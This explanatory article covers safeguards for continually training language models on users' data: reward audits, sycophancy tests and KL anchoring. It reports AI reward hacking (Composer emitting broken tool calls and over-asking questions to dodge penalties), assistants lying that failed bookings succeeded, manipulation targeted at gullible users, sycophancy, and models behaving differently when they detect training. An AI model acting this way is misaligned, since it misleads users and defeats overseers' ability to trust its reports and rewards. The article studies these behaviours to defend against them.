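# Safeguards for continual post-training of language models on production data

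## What does it mean to keep training a model on its own users' data?

Continual post-training means repeatedly updating a released language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and deploying each new version. It comes after pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns language and general knowledge by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. Some developers now train these later updates on production data, meaning records of real use of the deployed model. These records include explicit ratings, such as a thumbs-up, and signals the developer infers from what users do next, such as whether a programmer keeps the model's code or whether the next message is a complaint.

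Most language models keep the same weights from release until the developer replaces them with a new model. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) criticizes this practice because the model learns nothing from the tasks it performs for users. Running models for users now takes more computing power than training them, according to *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), and all of that use leaves a record that developers could train on. But the record shows how users reacted, which is only an imperfect sign of whether the model served them well.

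### How post-training works

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives one of the plainer public accounts of post-training. The developer starts with supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a pre-trained model's weights using a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. This makes the model more likely to produce similar responses. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weighting of the signals also matters, because adding a new one weakens the influence of the old ones unless the developer rebalances the set.

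A program can often rate code by running tests. Most chatbot requests have no such check, so developers use a reward model, which scores responses, and train another model to raise those scores. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes reward models that learn directly from users, including one that predicts how likely a response is to draw a "love" reaction.

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's behalf, mostly learn in simulation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its model this way. Cursor samples a coding problem, lets the model attempt it several times in an isolated copy of a user's working environment, scores the attempts on correctness, succinctness and engineering practice, and updates the weights. Simulating the person who oversees the work is much harder than simulating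 the computer. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes work out whether its environment is fake, and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

Training on live users removes that mismatch but creates other difficulties. Most users never rate anything, so the developer has to infer approval or annoyance from their behaviour. Each live request also yields only one response and one reaction, whereas in simulation Cursor can compare several attempts at the same problem. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an open reproduction of Cursor's method, therefore had to replace GRPO, a common algorithm that compares a group of responses to one prompt, with a noisier substitute. The bigger change for safety is that the experiments now affect customers. RL has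 to vary the model's behaviour to find out which variations score well, and in production customers receive the bad ones.

### One turn of the loop

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Cursor published in March 2026, describe the full cycle for Composer, the company's coding agent:

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint to users. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment.
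2. Software in the editor records what users do with the output, and data pipelines carry billions of tokens of these interactions (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) back to the training system.
3. Cursor distils the records into reward signals.
4. The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights in the light of those rewards, and applies the adjustment.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint against its test suites, looking for significant regressions from the previous version.
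6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys it, and the new checkpoint starts generating the next batch of data.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor releases the results through Auto, the setting in which it picks the model for the user.

Turning records into rewards is easier to grasp in the older and simpler case of Tab, Cursor's autocomplete, which guesses a programmer's next edit and displays the guess if it is confident enough. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post from 2025, give a worked example. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can set a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a displayed suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25. So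 displaying beats staying silent exactly when p exceeds a quarter, and Cursor doesn't need a separate model to estimate p. (The real reward also accounts for the length of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.)

The resulting Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If the volume of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose only about 1%. Nearly all the gain therefore comes from interrupting users less, which is a real improvement for autocomplete. The result also shows how strongly a reward of zero for doing nothing can shape a model. Cursor later found Composer exploiting a similar gap in its reward by asking questions instead of making risky edits.

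Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer, in which different users received different versions at the same time. Edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, without error bars. Like the reward, the first two measure how users respond, so they could not reveal whether the model had become better at pleasing users but worse at helping them.

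### Why the releases come so quickly

The mathematics of RL pushes towards frequent releases. Tab's training rests on a result known as the policy gradient theorem, which in its simplest form reads

∇J = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ].

Here J is the average reward, s is the situation (the state of the user's code), a is the suggestion, R is the reward it earned, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model makes that suggestion in that situation. To raise the average reward, the developer adjusts the weights to make each suggestion more likely in proportion to the reward it earned. E is an average over the suggestions that the *current* model makes. Data from the model version being trained is called on-policy data. Logged suggestions stop being on-policy after a single update, because they came from the version before it.

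Simulated training also needs fresh data. Cursor gets it by copying new weights to the machines that generate the attempts, sometimes halfway through an attempt, which takes engineering effort but doesn't affect users. With production data, the only way to find out how users respond to the new weights is to release them.

In 2025 Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. It could update Tab this often because Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, or roughly 25 to 33 million every 1.5 to 2 hours. Composer's five-hour cycle allows four new checkpoints a day. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in the year after its launch there in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers described updating their reward models and assistant roughly weekly on fresh feedback,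 though that feedback came from crowdworkers paid to talk to the model.

OpenAI and Cursor also seem to differ in where each update starts. OpenAI describes post-training a pre-trained base model and combining many small adjustments that its staff have tested separately. Cursor's live loop adjusts the weights already in use. If that reading is right, a flaw in one Composer checkpoint passes to the next through the weights, while at OpenAI it would have to re-enter through the data or the reward.

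A five-hour training cycle leaves too little time for full testing. OpenAI's review before a launch includes automated evaluations, long hands-on sessions with in-house experts, safety tests and a small A/B test, which can't all fit into five hours alongside data collection, training and deployment. Automated suites do fit. Cursor's main suite, CursorBench, consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. It is a demanding test of coding, with a median task that requires changes to 181 lines, against 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. But even a good suite can't detect an effect that takes longer than the cycle to appear. OpenAI needed about two days of live monitoring to recognise that its GPT-4o update of April 2025 had gone wrong. In two days, a five-hour cycle could produce up to nine more checkpoints, the first trained on conversations with the faulty model and the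 rest on conversations with its descendants.

Some effects take far longer than two days to appear. *SalesLoop* (2026) reports a 160-day A/B test of continuously running RL in a system that ranks sales leads. Conversions rose by 8.7% in one provincial market and by 4.7% in another. The smaller increase was barely statistically significant, and that market had a longer warm-up before the feedback loop took effect.

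One reason to train quickly is that, as Jackson and colleagues warn, training Composer on stale data would raise the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps. They also argue that cheating is harder with live users, because a programmer will complain about a broken project, whereas in simulation cheating only raises the model's score. This seems right for broken code. But they acknowledge that it depends on a reward that captures what users want, and a person who has just received a flattering answer has little reason to complain.

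### Who else trains this way

Few other developers have published anything comparable about a general-purpose model. InfoQ (2025) reported that Windsurf, a rival code editor, trained its SWE-1 models on user interactions from its own product and tested them in blind production experiments. A later Windsurf model was trained more cautiously. Applied Compute, which helped train it, says that customer code stayed out of the training and that feedback came from staff using the tool themselves. Jiang et al. (2025) describe AdLlama, an RL-trained model at Meta that writes variations of advertisers' text on Facebook. RLinf's reproduction has no live users yet, so a second language model scores completions from 0 to 10 in their place. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, which shows that the training system runs but is little evidence of how people would react.

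Cursor has said less on the subject since March 2026. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May, focuses on synthetic tasks, 25 times as many as for Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July, reports training on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including users' interactions with code and tools, but for one named release that Cursor built jointly with SpaceXAI. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, from August, describes supervised fine-tuning and RL tasks. None of the three posts mentions the five-hour loop, so they don't show whether it still runs.

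A system can also learn from deployment while its weights stay fixed. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent receives feedback after each task, at minimum a single bit indicating whether the outcome was right, and a memory system keeps the lessons for later tasks. This isn't continual post-training, and controls that inspect or restore checkpoints would miss a change stored in the memory.

### What can go wrong, and where the controls sit

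Developers who run the loop have five kinds of failure to guard against:

- Sycophancy, or flattery: the model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, because agreeable answers draw better reactions.
- Reward hacking: the model raises the measured reward without doing what the developer meant the reward to measure.
- Erosion of safety training: updates that chase user satisfaction weaken refusals and other cautious behaviour, which users seldom reward.
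- Slow cumulative drift: every checkpoint looks fine next to the one before it, and the fiftieth is a long way from the first.
- Bad combinations: several changes each look good in their own test and go wrong together, which is OpenAI's early diagnosis of its April 2025 update.

Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a model tends to respond, whether or not anyone intended it. Measuring drift requires a fixed reference, called a trusted checkpoint, which is an earlier checkpoint that passed full testing. The usual measure of distance from it is KL divergence, which quantifies, in nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new model q and a reference p, it is the average of log(q/p) over the responses that q gives, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response.

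Outsiders have a harder time because they often don't know that anything has changed. A silent update is a change to a deployed model or its serving system that the developer doesn't disclose to those who rely on it.

The controls attach to different points in the loop:

| Point in the loop | Control | How it works | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Reward audit | Checks what the reward favours before a model trains on it | Sycophancy, reward hacking |
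| Weight update | KL anchor | Adds a training penalty proportional to the KL divergence from a reference checkpoint | Erosion of safety training, drift |
| Weight update | Safety data in each update | Rehearses safety behaviour alongside the user signal | Erosion of safety training |
| Release | Release gate | Sets a test that a new checkpoint must pass before any user receives it, ideally with held-out evaluations: test sets that the developer keeps out of training and out of the choice of training settings | Regressions, bad combinations |
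| Live traffic | Staged rollout | Releases to a growing share of traffic, with a decision to continue or stop at each step | Faults that appear only in real use |
| Live traffic | Drift monitoring | Tracks the model's behaviour over time against a fixed reference | Slow cumulative drift |
| Live traffic | Outside testing | Lets customers and researchers compare a model's present behaviour with its past behaviour | Silent updates |
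| Reversal | Rollback | Returns traffic to an earlier version | Whatever got past the other controls |

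## How can a reward learned from users be checked before a model is trained on it?

To audit a reward before training, an auditor must be able to score any response, including ones no user has seen. Raw user signals don't allow this, because users react only to responses they see. One solution is a reward model that predicts the signal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built such predictors for the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each predictor takes a conversation and a candidate response and estimates the probability of one reaction, such as a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, or another message within ten minutes. Meta built them to improve its chat models, but an auditor could also use them. The audit would then cover the predictor's mistakes as well as the users' biases, as it should, because training exploits both.

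### Do users' judgements reward agreement?

The worry about flattery goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). In existing data on human preferences, the team found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and preference models (reward models trained on people's choices) sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. All five AI assistants the team tested were sycophantic, but that doesn't establish that preference training caused this.

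Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it would. Idealised training on a reward r multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr) and then rescales, where β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model agrees with probability p. Training changes that probability by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones, and Z is the average over all of them. So agreement rises exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀, and for gentle training this comes down to whether agreeing responses earn more on average. To put invented numbers on it, if agreement always earned 1 and correction 0, a model that agreed 20% of the time would end up agreeing 40% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 2.

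Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worst when people rate answers to their own questions, because their misconceptions then affect the ratings. Almost all production data are of this kind. The conjecture is plausible, but they don't test it.

Other recent work suggests that preferences are less to blame for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three families of open models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 checkpoints and found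 that dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one. The two papers seem to disagree about base models. On a similar test, the OLMo 3 base model that Yang and colleagues used gave in 78.4% of the time, compared with 60.5% after fine-tuning. It's hard to run a conversational test on a model that hasn't learned to converse, so I'd put little weight on either paper's base-model results.

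These results are a good reason to clean up fine-tuning data as well, but they offer little reassurance to a developer training on live users. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for a model that never agrees with false beliefs, so a biased reward has nothing to amplify. But a production loop starts from a model that already agrees some of the time, so a biased reward can amplify that agreement substantially.

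### Matched pairs

The basic audit compares responses that differ in agreement or flattery and in as little else as possible. Shapira and colleagues carried it out on public reward models as follows:

1. Take factual questions with known answers and add a mistaken belief, for instance by having the user tentatively suggest a wrong answer.
2. Generate 128 responses to each prompt, instructing the model to endorse the mistake in 64 of them and to correct it in the other 64.
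3. Score all the responses with the reward model and centre the scores within each prompt.
4. Compare the two groups on their averages and on their highest scores, and count the prompts on which agreement earns more.

The reward models scored agreement above correction on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged the model's first answer. Because correction scored higher on most prompts, a developer who looked only at one average over all prompts could easily miss the bias.

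A weakness of this procedure is that a model told to agree may also write more warmly or at a different length. *SWAY* (2026) avoids this by holding the factual content fixed and changing only the stance that the user expresses. It tests the model's answers, but the same design can be used to test rewards. An auditor can score one response twice, once after a user who believes the claim and once after a user who believes the opposite. The response is identical, so any difference in reward comes from the user's stance. To test for flattery, the auditor can score the same answer with and without an opening sentence of praise.

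At Meta, Nie and colleagues use a less resource-intensive check for surface features. They compare how often a feature, such as an emoji or stock phrase, occurs in preferred and rejected responses, and drop comparison pairs whose lengths or emoji counts differ too much.

### Pushing the reward to its extreme

An audit of average scores can miss behaviour that training will favour. Suppose every response that corrects the user scores 0.5, while responses that agree with the user score 0 nine times out of ten and 3 one time in ten. Agreement averages 0.3, so the reward seems to favour correction. But suppose a model agrees 20% of the time, and we draw n responses and keep the highest-scoring one. With n = 4, the response we keep agrees only 8% of the time, which looks like an improvement. That rises to 28% with n = 16 and 73% with n = 64, because larger samples are more likely to include one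 of the rare agreeing responses that score 3.

In a best-of-n test, the auditor samples n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. The auditor repeats this with growing values of n, plots the rate of the unwanted behaviour against n, and reads the winning responses at the largest n to see what kinds of response the reward model scores highest. Shapira and colleagues checked that this test agrees with the matched-pair test. They split their prompts by whether the reward model had scored agreement higher in the matched pairs. Sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where it had, and fell on the rest.

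Best-of-n sampling shows which of the model's current responses a reward favours, but training may discover others. If the reward has no ties, choosing the best of n responses shifts the model's response distribution by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 3.2 nats for n = 64 and only 5.9 for n = 1,000. RL can move the model further because it draws new responses from each updated model, so a way to exploit the reward that is too rare to appear in a thousand draws can still become more common over many updates.

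Meta encountered over-optimisation in a product. For each new version, it measured how often its reward model preferred the new model's responses to the old one's. Successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. Version 12 scored 70.7% on prompts from user traffic but 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In the A/B test, it barely changed how many users engaged (+0.05%) and reduced the depth of their engagement by 2.9%. Meta then set a ceiling of 65%, with 60% as the target, and versions 13 to 15 stayed within it and did better. One failure and three successes are weak evidence for the 65% figure, but a reward score that rises sharply on one set of prompts and falls on another is a good warning sign and is easy to check. However, the ceiling protects only engagement, which is what Meta was optimising.

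### Which users supply the approval?

An average also hides which users approve. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration. The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with ordinary safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate the responses. The simulated users talked about a harmful habit, tried to book a ticket through a tool that always failed, asked whether to try something risky, or asked political questions. In each round, the assistant held conversations and was trained on the best- and worst-rated ones. The updated assistant then started the next round, much as in a production loop.

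When all the users gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through, which worked because users couldn't see the error message. It also encouraged users who wanted to keep drinking or stealing.

The team then made the habit setting more realistic. Most simulated users now rewarded sound advice, and a small share, whom the paper calls "gameable", rewarded encouragement. A short background on each user implied that gameable users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to recognise them from the background and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held in a variant that didn't tell the model these users were gullible. Average reward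 could hardly have revealed the problem, because a gain of half a point from 2% of users raises the overall average by only a hundredth of a point.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **Mixing in safety data.** Even when up to 75% of the training data came from standard safety datasets, harmful behaviour in the habit setting fell very little. The model's scores on public safety benchmarks improved all the same, so the remedy made the model look safer than it was.
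- **Filtering with a judge.** A second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and vetoed harmful ones before training. The team tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and using the vetoed conversations as negative examples. These filters often reduced the harm, though none was clearly best. In the booking setting the filter stopped the lies, and the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

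In the booking and risky-advice settings, the judge often didn't recognise the harm. In the habit and political settings, it removed much of the harm, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that got through. The assistant's reasoning didn't help detect any of this, because when the team let the assistant think in a private scratchpad, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's good.

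A developer can repeat the matched pairs and the best-of-n test within each user group and topic, and look for groups where the reward favours the opposite behaviour. This only finds groups that the developer thought to define, and later work shows that it can miss a harm that falls on everybody. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with simulated users whose emotional reaction was the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the model couldn't see which ones. The team varied the share of such users from 0% to 50% and tested each model on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong, using the community's verdict as the correct answer.

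The model became readier to endorse everyone, rather than targeting particular users. Without validation-seekers in training, it told people who were at fault that they were in the right about as often as before (34–36% of the time, compared with 34%). Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised that rate by three to four points. The rate rose almost as much for people who explicitly asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points) as for those who didn't (13 points). The model still distinguished people at fault from those who weren't at least as well as before, but it endorsed both groups more readily. When the team stated the users' goals during training, the targeting that Williams and colleagues had found returned, and the model endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time whether or not they were at fault.

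Breaking results down by group reveals targeting, but detecting a general shift requires comparing the trained model with the starting model on cases where someone other than the user has settled the right answer. Existing benchmarks for sycophancy and empathy missed the shift in this study and most of the manipulation in the earlier one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should audit and report the mix of users as they would the reward function, which seems right. Their cleanest results come from one small model. Among the empathy-trained models they examined from other teams, five of the six usable ones endorsed at-fault posters more than their base models did, though these models also differ from their bases in many other ways.

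Both experiments rely on simulated users, who may not behave like real ones. In *PRISM-X* (2026), simulated users were more sycophantic than real users from the start. In conversations with real users, the user's sycophancy and the model's reinforced each other, but with simulated users, the model became less sycophantic when the user became more so. Simulations may therefore overstate how easily users approve and understate how much users and models increase each other's sycophancy. It isn't clear which error is larger.

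Breaking results down by topic or type of case can also show where a reward learned from users is useful. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, for a model that recommends products at the retailer JD.com. The reward came from a ranking system trained on shoppers' past behaviour, and shoppers can only click on what the site shows them. On lists of 50 candidates, the reward moved the item the shopper went on to choose up by only half a place on average. In the 42% of cases that were hard for the model, it moved the item up by 11.4 places. Part of that gain comes from how the cases were selected, because the model had ranked the right item 30th on average and shuffling the list at random would have moved it up about five places. The remaining six or so places are a real signal, which the overall average had hidden.

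### Comparing with a trusted reward

In another audit, the auditor scores the same responses with both the user-derived reward and a reference that doesn't depend on users' reactions. The reference can be a panel of trained raters or a language model that applies a rubric based on written behaviour rules. The auditor then reads the responses on which the two scores differ most, starting with those that users liked but the reference scored low.

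Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Over Clicks*, built such a reference for an Alibaba shopping assistant that suggests follow-up questions. Shoppers may click on a suggestion that the assistant can't answer or that rests on a false claim about a product. The team's rubric scores each suggestion on whether the assistant can answer it, whether it is factually sound and whether it moves the conversation on. It multiplies the three scores, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. On a sample of 500 suggestions, the AI judge they used for evaluation agreed with human annotators 90.4% of the time. They used clicks only to choose examples for the initial fine-tuning, and used the rubric for RL. In online tests, versions with higher rubric scores tended to have more chat activity. That is encouraging, but they compared only a few versions, and a model could learn to exploit the errors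 of a judge that is wrong about one time in ten.

A reference also has to be independent of what it is checking, which is easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues replaced the users' emotional reaction with a rating of the whole conversation by another model, which wasn't told what the user wanted and whose instructions didn't mention agreement. Raising the share of validation-seekers in training from 0 to 50% still increased endorsement of at-fault posters who had asked for honesty by 13 points, compared with 17 under the old rating. The conversations included the users' pleased replies, and the new ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the users' emotional reactions. A reference judge should be given only the prompt and the response, not what the user said afterwards.

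### Where the signal is missing or never negative

All the tests so far assume that every response gets a score. Both reward hacks that Cursor has described in Composer came from gaps in the scoring.

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and Cursor originally dropped any example with an invalid call from the training data. Composer learned to emit broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts could never earn a negative reward. The model need not have planned this. Training makes failed attempts less likely, and a model's probabilities must add up to one, so outputs that training never penalises become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't report how the company found the problem.

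In the other, subtler case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, and it can't be penalised for code it doesn't write. Cursor does want Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalise asking too many, so the editing rate would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

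An auditor could have looked for both gaps before training by calculating, for each kind of action (an edit, a question, a tool call, a refusal), the share of records that reach the training data and the lowest possible reward. If an action's records often go missing or its reward can't fall below zero, the model can use that action to avoid bad scores. The auditor would also need to sort the missing records by task difficulty, because a small share missing overall can be a large share of the hard tasks. Best-of-n sampling would have missed the broken calls because they had no score to rank.

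Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such hacks harder to get away with, because each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. I think this holds for failures that a user notices soon and that the pipeline records as failures, but those aren't the hacks that most need catching. Neither of their own examples supports their argument. A user may well have been annoyed by a broken tool call, but Cursor threw away the record. Any single clarifying question could look sensible, and the problem showed up only in a statistic over many conversations. In the simulated bookings, the users were happy because they didn't know that anything had gone wrong.

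Silence is the most common gap, and developers treat it in different ways. Meta's predictors count every response without a given reaction as a negative example for that reaction. They also count any message within ten minutes as continuing the conversation, so an angry correction scores the same as a delighted reply. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) uses a stricter rule, in which a language model first decides whether the user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Silence, sarcasm, moving on and thanks for the effort don't qualify, and only clear verdicts get a score, from 0 to 100. This avoids mistaking politeness for approval, but it leaves more responses unscored, as happened with Composer's broken tool calls. A developer who adopts the rule should track which behaviours draw unclear reactions, and whether those behaviours are becoming more common.

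### Limiting the user signal, and auditing the sum

An audit will rarely find a user signal free of flaws, so developers have to decide how much influence to give it. Meta used trained annotators' preferences as the primary reward because it could control their quality, and treated user signals as auxiliary. It used only two user signals, the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of a continued conversation, and only to select examples for fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues call the use of such signals in RL an open question.

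A developer who does want the signal in the reward can cap it. Let r be the primary reward, u the user signal, w its weight and c the cap:

R = r + w · clip(u, −c, c).

The user signal can change the difference in reward between two responses by at most 2wc, however pleased or annoyed the user is. If the primary reward subtracts 1 for a factual error, keeping 2wc below 1 ensures that user approval can't outweigh that penalty.

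Xu and colleagues instead decide case by case whether to use the reward. They use it only when the model is struggling with a case and the reward clearly separates the right item from irrelevant ones. Otherwise, they use ordinary supervised learning. The share of cases with the right item in the top ten rose from 11.0% to 12.2% at the best checkpoint and was 11.6% at the last. The check requires a known right answer, which a chatbot request usually lacks.

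Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest λ that stops training from increasing agreement, which is (1/β) log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the earlier example of rare, high-scoring flattery, the penalty needed is zero at β = 0.1, 0.57 at β = 1 and 1.36 at β = 2, so a penalty that suits gentle training will be too small for harder training. The method also needs a detector for agreement with false beliefs, and training can exploit the detector's mistakes. The paper doesn't test the full method.

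The combined reward needs its own check even if each part passes separately, because the model trains on the total. In the booking experiment, user approval penalized admitting the error and the judge's veto ruled out lying. Together they made talking the user out of the trip the best strategy, which neither would have done alone. A similar problem occurred in OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025, in which a new thumbs-up signal weakened the older signals.

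Rescaling rewards during training can cancel the cap on the user signal. The GRPO algorithm subtracts the average reward of the group of responses it is comparing and divides by their standard deviation. If the primary reward is the same for every response in the group, as it might be on a question of opinion, the only differences come from the user signal, and the division scales them to a standard deviation of one however small w and c are. The cap then has no effect on the prompts where flattery is easiest. The matched pairs and the best-of-n test should therefore run on the combined reward as the training code computes it, including filters, clipping and rescaling, and again whenever a weight changes.

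Even a small weight on the user signal needs monitoring when training is repeated, because lowering the weight mostly delays the signal's effect unless something else ties the model to a fixed reference. In the idealised training described above, ten updates at a tenth of the strength have the same effect as one update at full strength, provided that each starts from the previous checkpoint and the reward stays the same. The model that went from agreeing 20% of the time to 40% would still make that change, and at one update every five hours it would take about two days.

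## What does anchoring to a trusted checkpoint prevent?

A KL anchor counters the build-up of small changes over repeated updates by penalising divergence from a reference checkpoint. The developer doesn't need to know what is wrong with the reward, so the anchor can hold back a behaviour that no audit looked for. But KL divergence measures only how much a model has changed, so the anchor holds back improvements as well.

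### The objective and its optimum

The developer trains the model π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y is the model's response, r is the reward, π_ref is the reference and β is the weight on the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give this as the usual objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trains on a reward learned from people's judgements. In a typical implementation, the training code compares the probability that each model gives to every token of a response, so it needs a frozen copy of the reference alongside the model in training.

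On each prompt, the best possible model has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. For any model π, the objective on prompt x equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π is π*, so π* is the optimum.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, rewrites this as a comparison of two outputs. Their odds under the trained model are their odds under the reference, multiplied by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. So a reward advantage of exactly β multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If one response earns a point more than another, training multiplies its odds by 1.1 at β = 10 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. (This β is the inverse of the one in Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy,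 where a larger value meant harder training.)

Anchoring to a trusted checkpoint protects best against behaviour that the checkpoint almost never shows. It gives little protection against faults that the checkpoint already has, which usually include sycophancy. If the checkpoint would never give a response, the trained model won't either. A response that the checkpoint gives once in a million times needs a reward advantage of about 14β to reach even odds, while one that it gives 20% of the time needs only 1.4β.

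### Penalty, hard limit and early stopping

With a penalty, the developer chooses β, but how far the model moves from the reference also depends on the reward. If a new user signal doubles the reward differences between responses, the model moves further, even though β and the reference are unchanged.

The developer can instead set a hard limit on the distance from the trusted checkpoint, maximising the reward subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ K. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies this constraint. The optimum has the same exponential form as before, with β set so that the distance equals K. This protects against a change in the scale of the reward, but the model will move the full distance even if the remaining reward differences are tiny. Once the model has learned most of what the reward can teach it, moving further exploits the reward's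 mistakes. Some developers combine the two methods by adjusting β during training to keep the distance near a target.

With early stopping, the developer tracks the model's distance from the trusted checkpoint, or a score that the model isn't training on, and halts the run when that measurement crosses a threshold. The checkpoint isn't part of the training objective. Early stopping is easy to do, but it limits only one run. In a production loop, each run begins where the last one stopped, so the developer has to keep measuring from the same trusted checkpoint to limit the total change.

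### What an average can hide

Developers usually report KL divergence as an average over many prompts, and a small average can hide a complete change of behaviour on a few of them. Suppose that on 1% of prompts, the reference gives a certain type of response 5% of the time and the trained model always gives it. The KL divergence on those prompts is at least ln 20, or about 3 nats, but if nothing else has changed, the average over all traffic is about 0.03 nats. A developer with a limit of 0.1 nats, for example, would see no problem. Yet those prompts could come from people asking about self-harm, or from the small group of gullible users in Williams and colleagues' simulations. The same 0.03 nats spread evenly over all prompts would raise a 5% behaviour to only about 11%.

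A limit on the average distance from the trusted checkpoint can allow a large change on rare prompts. A penalty doesn't have this weakness, because it weighs the reward against the distance on each prompt. With a penalty coefficient of β, the reward must favour a response type by about 7.5β to raise its share from 5% to 99% on a set of prompts, however rare those prompts are. Developers who rely on a hard limit or early stopping should therefore also check the distance within each topic and user group, and the largest distances as well as the mean.

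Averaging the divergence over tokens is misleading in the same way. A divergence of only 0.006 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over a 500-token response, which is enough to raise the probability of a behaviour from 5% to 100%.

Staying close to a checkpoint's individual actions may not be enough for agents, which take many actions in a row. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained a controller that gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A controller that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the original controller's choices, but over time its patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. With the best-tuned KL penalty on actions, the controller scored −73.4 on the true objective, far better than the −599 it scored without any penalty but no better than the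 original's −72.6. A penalty on changes in how often the controller reached each combination of state and action raised the score to about −48. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot's single reply, but not for a coding agent that makes hundreds of tool calls, where a small change in each action can leave the user's project in a very different state.

### Fixed and moving anchors

A production loop updates the model many times, so the developer must decide whether the reference stays fixed or moves with the model. The simplest option is to anchor each update to the previous version, which is already in memory. This keeps each update small but doesn't limit how much the model changes in total.

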